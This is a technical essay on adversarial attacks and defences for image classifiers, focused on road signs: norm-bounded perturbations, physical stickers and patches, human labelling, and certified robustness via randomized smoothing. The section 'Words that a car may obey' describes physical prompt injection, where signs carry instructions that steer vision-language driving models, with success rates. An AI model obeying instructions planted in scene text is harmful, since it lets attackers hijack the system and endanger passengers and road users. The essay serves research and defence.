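Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One tested a grid of rotations and shifts. Another searched an L-infinity ball, using the model's outputs to estimate which changes would do the most damage. A third searched for small L2 changes using only the model's final decisions. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, reports accuracy at 80% coverage. Coverage is the share of images on which a model answers, so these scores exclude the 20% on which it is least confident.

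| Model | Unaltered | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, undefended baseline | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two digits, adversarially trained baseline | 100% | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Bird or bicycle, baseline trained on the contest's extra images | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Bird or bicycle, baseline trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
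| Bird or bicycle, entry of January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Bird or bicycle, entry of December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The baselines again show that robustness to one kind of change poorly predicts robustness to another. The ImageNet model handled most rotations and shifts but failed on nearly all the images with norm-limited perturbations.

The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence of performance on arbitrary pictures, because the entrants knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had easily passed part of the warm-up by adding random noise to a model's input and making it report full confidence in every answer. These changes stopped both norm-limited attacks by depriving them of the information they needed. Brown and colleagues expected entrants to find similar tricks, and planned the open contest to expose these.

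That contest very probably never took place, so it produced no evidence on whether any model could withstand 90 days of attacks with arbitrary pictures. The project's page still says that the organisers are verifying the December 2019 entry and preparing to launch the contest, and it reports neither a launch nor a prize. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of this notice dated April 2020 and records the last change to the project's files on 17 September 2020. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, an index entry updated in December 2025, gives the same date.

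### Diffusion models and human checks

Newer attacks generally replace the adversarial network with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adjusts the picture at each step to make the target model more likely to give the label the attacker wants. *VENOM* (2025) lets the attacker guide the generation with text. Diffusion models can produce detailed photographs of many kinds of object, whereas Song and colleagues worked with digits and faces. DiffSign, the 2025 method for making false road signs, put its generated patterns on printed posters.

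*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found that many papers on unrestricted attacks never asked people to judge the images, or relied on automatic measures that predict human judgement poorly. It tested six attacks, three that change colours and three based on diffusion models, against an adversarially trained classifier. This classifier was the most robust of its architecture in the RobustBench ranking at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The 346 participants rated individual images from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2). To pass, an attack's images had to score within 0.2 points of real photographs on average, and none of the six did.

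Fazlija and colleagues use "unrestricted" more narrowly than the 2018 groups did. Their definition requires an attack to start from an image that the model labels correctly and alter it without people noticing, which excludes images made from scratch. Their participants didn't compare each altered image with its original, so the test is closer to measuring whether an image is non-suspicious than whether it is indistinguishable from the original.

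The broader definition requires only that people agree on the label, so an image that fails this test can still qualify. Failing also doesn't show how an object would look at the roadside. A participant may notice an unnatural texture in a photograph, but a driver who sees a painted board has no reason to wonder whether software edited it.

### When the right answer is unclear

Whether an image counts as an unrestricted adversarial example depends on how people label it, and their labels depend on how the experimenter collects them. Suppose that snow covers part of a speed-limit sign, that each viewer independently has an 80% chance of reading it as a 30, and that a model reads it as an 80. The picture will count as an adversarial example about 94% of the time if a majority of five viewers must read it as a 30, but only about 51% of the time if three viewers must all do so.

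Brown and Olsson say they discard ambiguous pictures to make the task as easy as possible for defenders. But a car will still encounter ambiguous signs and must respond to them. An attacker could even make an ambiguous sign on purpose, one that half of all drivers would misread too. A car's mistake on such a sign might cause a crash, but it would not count as an unrestricted adversarial example.

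A stop sign printed on a T-shirt raises a different problem, because the correct output depends on the question, even when people agree on the answer to each one. People will say the shirt shows a stop sign, so a model that gives that label is right. They will also say that traffic doesn't have to stop for it, so a car that brakes is wrong. Experimenters therefore have to choose the question before they can judge whether the model made an error.

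The contest avoids this difficulty by rejecting depictions. For road signs, that rule would exclude the T-shirt, and the rule against partly hidden objects could exclude a stop sign with stickers on it. Rejecting depictions is also harder for signs than for birds, because a traffic sign is itself a printed picture. A good replica may look exactly like an official sign and differ only in who put it up.

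Now suppose a lorry carries an advertisement with a photograph of a 30 km/h sign. People who see only a tight crop around the sign will call it a speed limit, just as a sign classifier would. If they see the whole lorry, they'll say the sign doesn't apply to traffic. The lorry also moves with the cars around it, while a real sign stays still, so a short video may resolve the question when a single picture can't. The correct label therefore depends on how much of the scene the labellers can see.

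DiffSign's posters are the reverse case, because most people see no real sign in them. They count as unrestricted adversarial examples only if "no sign" is one of the labels. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, a pattern that looked like neither object would have been invalid, even if a model classified it as a bird with high confidence.

### Words that a car may obey

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can read any words in view. An attacker could put up a sign with instructions and leave everything else unchanged. Researchers call this physical prompt injection (*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

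*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue et al., 2026) points out that the same words can be helpful or dangerous. A sign reading "TURN RIGHT" may guide a car around a roadblock, refer to a car park the passenger doesn't want, or lead the car off a cliff. A system is easy to hijack if it obeys all such signs, but it will drive into the roadblock if it ignores them all.

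The tests covered seven models released in 2024 and 2025. The dataset includes autonomous driving, but the two main test scenarios were image editing and household tasks. Most of the models could read text placed in a picture, but many ignored it when planning what to do. In the image-editing task, a system built on GPT-4o followed plainly written helpful notices about 56% of the time and misleading ones about 8%. Most of the other models were more easily led by misleading text than by helpful text.

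Chang and colleagues also tested pixel noise with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. When they optimised the noise with full access to the open model Qwen2.5-VL, it made the model follow the attacker's misleading instruction in up to 94% of cases, while written text worked on that model less than 6% of the time. The same noisy images had almost no effect on GPT-4o, which followed misleading text up to 29% of the time when the wording was more forceful. They didn't optimise the noise for GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o resists pixel attacks. But the noise results on either model would have poorly predicted how that model responds to written signs.

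The proposed defence has one component read the text in the scene and another decide whether to follow it or the user. With it, six of the seven models followed at least 90% of the helpful notices, and none followed more than about 3% of the misleading ones. The seventh followed only 38% of the helpful notices.

A label for the sign alone cannot capture this kind of error, because the model reads the words correctly. People would have to judge what the car should do, which requires seeing the road ahead and knowing where the passenger wants to go.

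### Cost, search and proof

Human labelling is slow, but a single test needn't be expensive. Fazlija and colleagues recommend about 50 participants, each working 18 minutes at £9 an hour, which comes to £135 for one attack before fees. Recruiting suitable people adds to the work. In their first three experiments, they invited 322 people and could use the answers of only 196.

Training for a hundred passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with one attacked version of each image per pass, produces five million pictures. If three people each took ten seconds to label every picture, labelling would take nearly 42,000 hours and cost about £375,000 at the same rate. A norm budget avoids this expense because it lets the original labels be reused. Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o could serve as a first screen for visible alterations, but it consistently flagged images from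 only four of the six attacks.

A second objection is that no search covers all the images that people can recognise. Song and colleagues' method finds only images that its generator can produce, and a generator trained on clean signs may never produce a rusty one. If the search finds no errors, the model may still make them on other images. Attacks within a norm ball can also miss errors, but researchers can at least compare many attacks on exactly the same set of images. The contest would have relied on competing attackers to search more widely, but a win would have shown only that nobody broke the defence in 90 days.

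Brown and colleagues defend the wider search by counting images. With an L-infinity budget of 16 levels, each pixel can take about 32 of its 256 possible values, so the balls around all ImageNet test images contain a vanishingly small share of all possible images. This count supports the wider search less than it seems to, because nearly all the images outside the balls are static that nobody would label.

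The lack of a certificate is harder to fix. A proof needs an exact description of the inputs it covers, and nobody has one for all the pictures that people would call a stop sign. Writing one would amount to building a perfect classifier, much as Tramèr and colleagues showed for distances that match human labels. Researchers could try to prove something about every output of a particular generator, but the proof wouldn't cover signs that the generator can't draw. Limits on physical quantities, such as a sticker's area, could also make the set of inputs precise enough for a proof, but they would restrict the attacker again.

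Finally, the set includes pictures that nobody could stage on a road, because it contains every norm-budget example, even those that depend on setting individual pixel values in the sky. This matters less if the definition is a goal for designers, since a model with no unrestricted adversarial examples would also withstand every sticker, shadow and camera angle that leaves a sign legible. But the definition is too broad to describe what an attacker can do, and it also leaves out some attacks that are easy to carry out. Anyone can put a bag over a stop sign, for example, but the resulting picture isn't an adversarial example because people and the model would agree that no sign is visible.

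## Whether norm robustness carries over to physical attacks

A model trained to resist every change in the ε-ball might also resist stickers and shadows, although they lie outside it. Experiments can separately test whether robustness in the ball is sufficient against physical attacks, or at least helps, and whether it is necessary, meaning that a model that fails inside the ball will also fail on the road. Few defenders of norm budgets claim that such robustness is sufficient, but anyone who cites a norm-budget score as evidence about road safety relies on some version of that claim.

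### Eyeglasses and stickers

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested the two leading norm-based defences of the time, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, against patterned eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. The adversarial training used L-infinity budgets of 4 to 32 grey levels. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common answer.

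The researchers ran these tests digitally. They drew the frames and stickers onto stored pictures and searched for the most damaging pattern to fill them, with full knowledge of each model. They ignored printing and changes of viewpoint, which makes their attacker somewhat stronger than a real one. The reported accuracies are therefore pessimistic, but the comparison between models is still useful.

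The face classifier had to recognise ten people, and without any defence it labelled 98.94% of unaltered pictures correctly. The frames covered 6.5% of each picture. The best adversarially trained model, with a budget of eight levels, labelled fewer than 70% of faces correctly when they were unaltered and fewer than 40% under strong attacks. Raising the budget in stages during training preserved more accuracy on unaltered faces but gave much less protection against the frames. Smoothed models fell below 20% accuracy even under fairly weak attacks, and often to nearly zero under strong ones.

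For the sticker attack, Wu and colleagues used 40 pictures of stop signs, each 32 pixels square, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. The table shows the accuracy of the best model of each kind as the attacker takes more steps to improve the pattern.

| Classifier | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
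| Adversarially trained, budget raised to 16 levels | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Smoothed | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Both defences helped, but most of the other adversarially trained models did at best marginally better than the undefended one. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the gap between 25% and 42.5% is only seven signs out of 40. Smoothing was the weaker defence on faces but the stronger one on signs.

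A further test used a patch, a square sticker designed to work on many pictures. On traffic signs, the best adversarially trained model beat the undefended one at every patch size. On faces, the undefended model did better against small patches. When the patch covered 5% of the picture, it labelled 80.69% of faces correctly, while the eight adversarially trained models scored between 21.80% and 57.38%. Errors on unpatched faces explain only part of this gap, because one of the eight labelled 97.89% of faces correctly without the patch but only 52.49% with it. All eight beat the undefended model only when the patch covered at least a fifth of the picture.

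### Too hard to learn, or the wrong attack

Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for these weak results. Resisting norm-bounded changes might be so hard that the models never learned to do it, or they might have learned it well but it was the wrong kind of robustness for physical attacks.

Wu and colleagues also attacked the same kinds of model with the small perturbations used in training. Under an L-infinity attack of eight levels, a face model whose training budget had risen to 16 levels kept 73.62% accuracy, while the undefended model fell to 0%. On traffic signs, the corresponding figures were 86.76% and 24.65%. A smoothed face model kept 82.98% under an L2 attack of size 3, which reduced the undefended model to 3.19%. Because the defenses worked against these perturbations, the researchers attributed their weakness against physical attacks to the mismatch between those attacks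 and the norm ball.

The evidence supports them at the budgets they tested, though their L-infinity attack took only 20 steps and a stronger one would probably have lowered the scores. At larger budgets, the other explanation is also right. An L-infinity ball that contains a black sticker on white paint needs a radius of at least 100 pixel levels, and training failed well below that. Without staged increases in the radius, training made no progress on faces at 16 levels. At 32 levels, even staged training produced sign classifiers that mislabelled more than 90% of unaltered stop signs.

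These networks were small, and the sign classifier had only four layers, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would score. But later tests have also found that norm robustness carries over unevenly to physical attacks.

### Where norm-based training helped

Tong and Vorobeychik had already obtained a more favourable result with malicious PDF files. A malware detector converts each file into a list of features, such as the kinds of object it contains. Norm-based attacks edit this list directly, with a penalty for large changes, even if no working file matches the result. A real attacker has to edit the file itself and keep the malicious code working.

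*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) trained detectors on norm-based attacks and then tested them with EvadeML. EvadeML inserts, deletes and swaps objects in actual PDF files, then runs each result in an isolated environment to check that it is still harmful. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML found no version that escaped detection.

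| Detector | Undefended | Trained on norm-based attacks | Trained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, uses file structure | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost, uses file structure | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate, uses file content | 2% | 100% | 96% |

Norm-based training greatly improved all three detectors, and on PDFRate it did slightly better than training on the real attack. But it also made the detectors worse at catching ordinary malware when the false-alarm rate was kept very low.

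Tong and colleagues then improved the norm-based attack by barring the simulated attacker from changing a few features, eight of about 6,000 in SL2013. A real attacker can't change any of these features in isolation without disabling the malware. Training on the improved attack raised SL2013's score from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%.

When the researchers switched to MalGAN, an attack that only adds features to a file, most of the detectors trained on EvadeML caught nothing. The detectors trained on the improved norm-based attack caught every file. Training on one realistic attack can thus teach a model patterns specific to that attack, while a cruder mathematical attack covers more possibilities. This is a strong argument for using norms in training, but it doesn't show that a norm accurately describes the attacker.

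Most of these detectors use lists of yes-or-no features, which differ greatly from photographs. The gap between structure and content shows how much the results depend on what the numbers represent. Tong and colleagues left open whether norm-based training would protect vision systems against physical attacks.

### Attacks that the designer didn't foresee

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues measured how well robustness to one kind of attack carries over to others. They trained 48 models on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, using eight kinds of attack. They scored the models trained on L-infinity and L2 attacks on the other six kinds: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG data, simulated fog, simulated snow and a striped noise pattern.

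Each score compares a model's accuracy against an attack, over six attack strengths, with the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. A score of 100 means the model does as well as if its designers had known the attack in advance. The last column averages the scores for the six unforeseen attacks.

| L-infinity budget in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | L-infinity score | Unforeseen-attack score |
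|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 level | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 levels | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 levels | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 levels | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 levels | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training with small budgets tripled the unforeseen-attack score with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Beyond eight levels, the L-infinity score kept rising for a while, but the unforeseen-attack score fell. Training on L2 attacks transferred better, with an unforeseen-attack score of 50.7 at best. Kang and colleagues conclude that norm-trained models generalise poorly to unforeseen attacks. This is fair, since the scores stay near or below half of what direct training achieves, but the models were still far more robust than undefended ones.

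The average may overstate the robustness of the norm-trained models because it includes attacks similar to those used in training. L1 is a norm, and the JPEG attack searches an L-infinity ball around the compressed data. The result also depends on the strength of the attack. One L2-trained model seemed to resist mild elastic warping but failed when the warping was stronger. All the attacks were also digital. Even the weather attacks rely on changes that no one could make at the roadside, such as choosing the angle and brightness of falling snow.

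For some changes, norm training makes a model worse, as Rowe and colleagues found with rotations and shifts.

### A re-test on object detectors

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *PBCAT*, using newer defences on person detectors. One attack places a printed-looking patch on each person, and two others cover a person's clothes with either a repeating texture or a camouflage-like pattern. They expected L-infinity training to do poorly because it prepares a model for a different threat.

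The table gives the detectors' average precision under each attack. In each cell, the first number is for the undefended detector and the second is for the one with L-infinity training. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses people or reports people who aren't there.

| Detector | Patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 → 56.1 | 0.2 → 30.5 | 0.3 → 39.6 |
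| FCOS | 53.9 → 29.9 | 0.0 → 30.1 | 0.1 → 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 → 23.5 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 2.8 → 0.1 |

On Faster R-CNN, the norm-based defence did surprisingly well. It beat all ten defences of other kinds on both textures, and only two of them did better on the patch, although most were designed to stop patches. But the same training nearly halved FCOS's score against patches and left DN-DETR unable to resist either texture. Norm-based training alone therefore didn't predict which attacks a detector would resist.

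Li and colleagues also tested adding small perturbations to patch training. A Faster R-CNN trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly below the undefended detector, and under 2 against either texture. Adding noise of up to four grey levels across the whole picture raised the score to 72.8 against the patch and to 24.9 and 19.5 against the textures. As with the PDF detectors, the norm-bounded attack kept the model from overfitting to one realistic attack.

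All these scores come from digital tests. Li and colleagues consider that sufficient because physical attacks usually succeed less often than their digital versions. That supports using the scores as cautious estimates, but they don't measure how often an attack would work on a street. According to *AdvScene* (2026), that depends on the camera's path, the distance, the target's pose and the surroundings. Li and colleagues also tested their combined defence on four videos of people in patterned clothing, and it detected the people in most frames. They compared it only with an undefended detector, so the videos provide no evidence about norm training by itself.

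### Why the results vary so much

A simple classifier shows how norm training may help against one sticker and not another. Suppose the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the picture a stop sign if the total exceeds a threshold. Let W be the sum of the weights' absolute values, and let R be the amount by which the unaltered picture's total exceeds the threshold.

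An L-infinity attacker can lower the total by at most εW. Now take a sticker that changes each value it covers by at most a. If the covered values carry a share q of the total weight, the sticker can lower the total by at most aqW. The classifier therefore withstands

- every change in the ball if R > εW
- the sticker if R > aqW

A model that is robust within the ball is guaranteed to resist the sticker if q is at most ε/a. For a budget of 8/255 and a sticker that changes values by up to 0.5, ε/a is about 6.3%.

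If the classifier gives every pixel the same weight, a sticker over 2% of the picture covers 2% of the weight and does less damage than the worst change in the ball. If the classifier relies mainly on the letters, the same sticker might cover 20% of the weight and do about three times as much damage as that change. Training on the ball increases R relative to W, which helps against any sticker if q stays the same. But it doesn't limit q, so a well-placed sticker may become more effective if the model learns to depend on fewer pixels.

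This is only an illustration of how the mixed results could arise, since deep networks don't simply add up weighted pixels. It also shows why a single norm-budget score is a poor guide to robustness against stickers: the score depends on R and W, but the damage from a sticker also depends on q.

### The ball as a minimum requirement

Those who argue that norm robustness is necessary concede most of this. Carlini and colleagues claim only that a model that fails inside the norm ball will almost certainly fail under realistic threats too, and they present no experiment for this. Mangal and colleagues similarly call norm robustness a minimal requirement for using a model where safety or security is critical.

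The claim is true by definition for some attackers. A person who uploads pictures to a website and can alter them in any way can also alter them slightly, so a model that fails under slight changes fails against this person. An attacker on the road can't produce most of the perturbations in the norm ball, so the claim isn't true by definition for them.

Mangal and colleagues make an argument that doesn't depend on what an attacker can do. They describe a model that calls a cat a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Even if such a model is usually right, it relies on the wrong evidence. A perturbation that means nothing to people but changes the model's answer reveals the same fault. This diagnosis is convincing and gives engineers a reason to distrust the model, but they can't infer from it whether anyone could trigger the fault with a physical change, such as a piece of tape.

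They also argue that norm robustness is the basis for other kinds of robustness, and cite findings that improving it can improve robustness to other changes. The results from Kang and colleagues and from Li and colleagues partly support this, but the rotation tests and two of the three detectors show that improving norm robustness can also have no effect or do harm. They describe another benefit that matters more for ordinary driving than for attacks. Models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where small changes don't alter their answer. An answer that does change could therefore be a warning that the model may be wrong, even when nobody has tampered with the sign.

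Mangal and colleagues themselves say that the norm-budget threat model is too strong in one respect, because it assumes the attacker has complete control over the model's input. This weakens the idea that norm robustness is a minimum requirement, since a model can fail a test that gives the attacker unrealistic powers and still be safe against real attackers.

### Models that fail in the ball and resist other attacks

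Wu and colleagues trained a face classifier on pictures partly covered by an adversarially patterned rectangle. It labelled 97.83% of faces correctly when an adversarial patch covered a tenth of the picture. Under an L-infinity attack that could change each pixel value by up to eight levels, its accuracy was 0%, the same as the undefended model's. Traffic-sign classifiers trained the same way were 39% to 47% accurate under that attack, compared with 24.65% for the undefended one, so the training did give them some robustness to it.

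Rowe and colleagues trained classifiers on rotated and shifted images. These classifiers were robust to rotations and shifts but not to small perturbations, and they were more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinarily trained model.

These results disprove the claim that a model that fails inside the norm ball must fail against every realistic attack. They don't show that any of the models is safe, because each result covers only one family of changes and an attacker can use another. For example, a version of the PDF detector PDFRate that reduced every feature to yes or no completely withstood EvadeML without any defensive training, although norm-based attacks could still fool it. A different real attack, which makes malicious files resemble harmless ones, had some success against it. In this case, failure under norm-based attacks was a useful warning that EvadeML did not provide.

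### When a failure in the ball matters on the road

Let B be the ball around a picture, F the set of pictures the model gets wrong, and P, as before, the physical attacker's set. A successful norm-budget attack proves that B and F overlap, but a physical weakness requires P and F to overlap. The attack proves this directly only if some picture is in all three sets, meaning that someone could physically produce one of the failures in the ball.

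Some faint ballot patterns still worked after printing and scanning and others didn't, so you couldn't tell from a failure on digital images alone whether an attacker could exploit it on paper.

An attack is harder to stage on a road sign than on a ballot, because one fixed pattern has to work throughout the car's approach. Designing the pattern over many simulated views improves it, but *AdvScene* notes that this doesn't establish how well it works in a particular scene. To find out whether a failure in the norm ball matters, an engineer can restrict the change to the sign's surface, print it and film it from a moving car. If the model still fails, the film is the evidence of a physical weakness, and the norm-ball search only helped to find it.

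The necessity claim could still hold statistically. Models that fail on images in the norm ball might usually be the ones that fail on stickers and shadows, even if nobody can stage those images physically. Kang and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They compared an undefended model with twelve trained on L-infinity or L2 attacks, and the undefended model scored lowest both in the L-infinity ball and on unforeseen attacks. But among the trained models, the L-infinity score predicted the unforeseen-attack score poorly. The models trained with budgets of 1 and 32 levels had L-infinity scores of 46.4 and 88.1, but unforeseen-attack scores of 30.7 and 31.8.

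A proper test would measure many sign classifiers' accuracy on unaltered signs, on images perturbed within the norm budget, and on signs with printed stickers or real shadows filmed from a car. If accuracy within the budget predicted accuracy on the filmed signs better than accuracy on unaltered signs did, a norm-budget test would be an easy way to screen out weak models. The sample would have to include models defended in other ways, as the face classifier was by training on covered pictures. Otherwise, a correlation might reflect only that adversarially trained models tend to do better than undefended ones.

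## What a norm-bounded certificate says about a road scene

Unlike a test, a certificate rules out failure across a whole set of changes, including ones nobody has thought of yet. For a model F, a picture x and a radius ε, the usual certificate proves that

F(x′) = F(x) for every picture x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The formula has no term for the correct label, the sign or the attacker's tools. It guarantees that the model assigns the same label, right or wrong, to every image in the ball. The guarantee's usefulness on the road depends on the ball's size, the image at its centre and whether the model labels that image correctly.

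### A radius from random noise

Randomized smoothing, one of the two defences that Wu and colleagues tested against stickers, has a simple formula for the radius. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives it for any classifier f.

1. Add random noise to every value in the picture, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
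2. Define the smoothed classifier's answer as the label that f is most likely to return for such a noisy copy.
3. Run f on many noisy copies and use the counts to calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability of the top label. If p is not above one half, issue no certificate.
4. Otherwise, the smoothed answer stays the same under every change whose L2 size is less than

   R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(t) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point t standard deviations above the mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. When t is about 2.33, that share is 99%, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

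The proof considers the worst classifier that would fit the counts. When an attacker adds a change δ to the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ. The certifier knows only that f returned the top label on at least a share p of the original cloud. In the worst case, f returns other labels for everything beyond a flat boundary that lies directly in the cloud's path, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the move, the top label's share is

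Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

This share stays above one half if ‖δ‖₂ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p), and any other classifier consistent with the counts does at least as well.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger set containing this ball without knowing more about f. The ball's shape therefore comes from the choice of Gaussian noise, not from any study of what attackers do.

### The largest sticker that fits

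For the same 224 by 224 colour crop of a road sign, with noise of σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. A change of that size, spread evenly over the crop's 150,528 values, moves each one by 0.003, or about 0.8 grey levels. Changing all three colours of one pixel by half the pixel range produces an L2 change of 0.87, so the certificate covers such a change to one pixel but not to two. If a stop sign 76 cm wide filled the crop, that pixel would correspond to a sticker about 3 mm across.

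Taking more samples helps only a little. Even if f gives the same label on all n noisy copies, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius to about 3.8σ for 100,000 samples and about 4.35σ for a million, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. At σ = 0.5, the limit for 100,000 samples is a radius of 1.9, enough for a sticker about 7 mm across.

The sticker in the earlier comparison covers 2% of the crop and has an L2 size of 27.4. For a certificate based on 100,000 samples to include a change that large, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 7.2, seven times the range from black to white.

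No other method could certify that radius for every sign either. If two pictures have different correct labels, their certified balls can't overlap, because the model would have to give both labels in the overlap. Adding two black bars roughly turned the 30 km/h sign into an 80, at an L2 distance of 38.7. The certified radii of those two pictures can therefore add up to at most 38.7, so they can't both be 27.4.

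A sharper camera doesn't solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, which allows a larger certified radius. Doubling the crop's width and height roughly doubles the noise it can tolerate, but the same sticker then covers four times as many pixels, so its L2 size doubles too.

Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ImageNet classifiers were both correct and certified on 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, and on 12% at a radius of 3.0. The larger radius is about a ninth of the sticker's size. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds, so certifying all 256 frames of a car's approach to a sign would have taken nearly eight hours.

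The model may still resist a sticker that falls outside the certified ball. The smoothed sign classifiers that Wu and colleagues tested resisted some stickers, but the certificate neither predicts nor explains that result. Researchers have built certificates for patches and camera motion, which cover a different set of changes.

### Certificates from inside the network

Bound propagation analyses the network instead of sampling its outputs. It starts with the range of values each pixel may take and calculates the range of every number in the network, layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for the model's label is higher than the highest possible score for every other label, no image within the pixel ranges can change the label. The simplest version overestimates the ranges because it treats two numbers as independent even when both depend on the same pixel. For example,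 if a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting it from itself always gives zero, but this method calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Verification programs regain precision by splitting the problem into many cases, which can take exponentially longer as networks grow.

Lipschitz methods limit how fast a model's scores can change as its input changes. If the top score leads the next one by Δ, and a change of L2 size 1 can reduce that lead by at most K, the predicted class stays the same within a radius of Δ/K. Once K is known, the check is almost instant, which makes it practical in a moving car. Mangal and colleagues consider this approach the most promising route to certified models. But engineers usually calculate K by multiplying together a bound for each layer, so overestimates compound with depth. An overestimate of 10% in each of 20 layers makes K almost seven times too large and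 the radius almost seven times too small.

Bound propagation and Lipschitz methods work with fewer kinds of network than smoothing does, but their certificates are certain, while smoothing's hold only with high probability. Smoothing's chance of error adds up over many frames. At 99.9% confidence per certificate, the chance of at least one false certificate among 256 frames could reach about 23% if the errors were independent. Requiring 99.9% confidence for all 256 frames together fixes this and lowers the limit on the radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.7σ.

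### Future pictures

Each certificate is centred on one recorded picture, so a certificate issued before a drive doesn't cover the pictures that the camera will record during it. A fast enough method can certify each new picture as it arrives. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) therefore goes too far in objecting that only test inputs can have certificates, which leaves the guarantee for unseen data unclear.

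Suppose a parked car takes two pictures of the same sign, and sensor noise makes each pixel value differ by one grey level. The L2 distance between the pictures is about 1.5, so the second lies outside a ball of radius 1.16 around the first. The first picture's certificate therefore doesn't prove that the smoothed model will give both the same label, although it almost certainly will, because its base classifier can handle far heavier random noise.

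What certificates on a test set can support is a statement about average accuracy. Mangal and colleagues define verified robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a model both labels correctly and can certify at radius ε. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs, and let D′ be any distribution that an attacker can produce by changing inputs from D by at most ε. Their theorem is

verified robust accuracy on D ≤ accuracy on D′

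If a certified picture has the right label, an attacker who stays inside the ball can't change the model's answer. If the correct label also stays the same inside the ball, the answer remains right. Averaging over all pictures gives the theorem, under three assumptions:

- ordinary inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart;
- the correct label doesn't change within ε of any ordinary input;
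- the attacker starts from an input drawn from D and changes it by at most ε.

For small ε, the first two assumptions are reasonable, but they fail at larger radii. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, edited digits by hand within the proven budget, and people read the edited digits differently from the originals. The first assumption would also fail for the road signs if ε were large enough to include the sticker, because the 30 and 80 signs would have to be 54.8 apart and they are only 38.7 apart. At smaller radii, the third assumption excludes the sticker.

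The theorem also requires D to describe the pictures the car will meet, and accuracy can drop when it doesn't. A yearly contest between programs that try to prove properties of neural networks included a test problem with three networks trained on German traffic signs (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The most accurate of the three labelled 96.45% of German test pictures correctly, but only 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the test used only sign types that also appear in the German data. Verified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so it could be at most 81.50% on the Chinese pictures. A verified accuracy of 90% in Germany would therefore overstate the network's performance in China even if nobody attacked it.

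A test set is also only a sample from D, so the share measured on it may overstate the true one. Mangal and colleagues suggest allowing for this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet pictures. With a random sample of that size, we can be 99% confident that the measured share is no more than about 7 percentage points too high, so a measured 49% supports a claim of about 42%. Consecutive frames from one drive are much less informative than the same number of independent pictures, because they show the same few signs in the same weather.

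### Certificates for wrong answers

A car could instead try to certify the label for each picture as it arrives and ignore any label that isn't certified. Mangal and colleagues prove that if such a model returns a certified label, its input isn't an adversarial example. The proof assumes that the attacker changed the picture by at most ε. The original is then within ε of the altered picture, so the certificate guarantees that the model gives both the same label. A large sticker on a sign changes the picture by more than ε, so the theorem doesn't apply.

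Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) object in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that people describe a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, when it only gives a distance within which the model's answer cannot change. If the model is already wrong, the nearest different answer may be the correct one. A certificate for a misread stop sign then proves that no change to the picture within that distance will correct the mistake.

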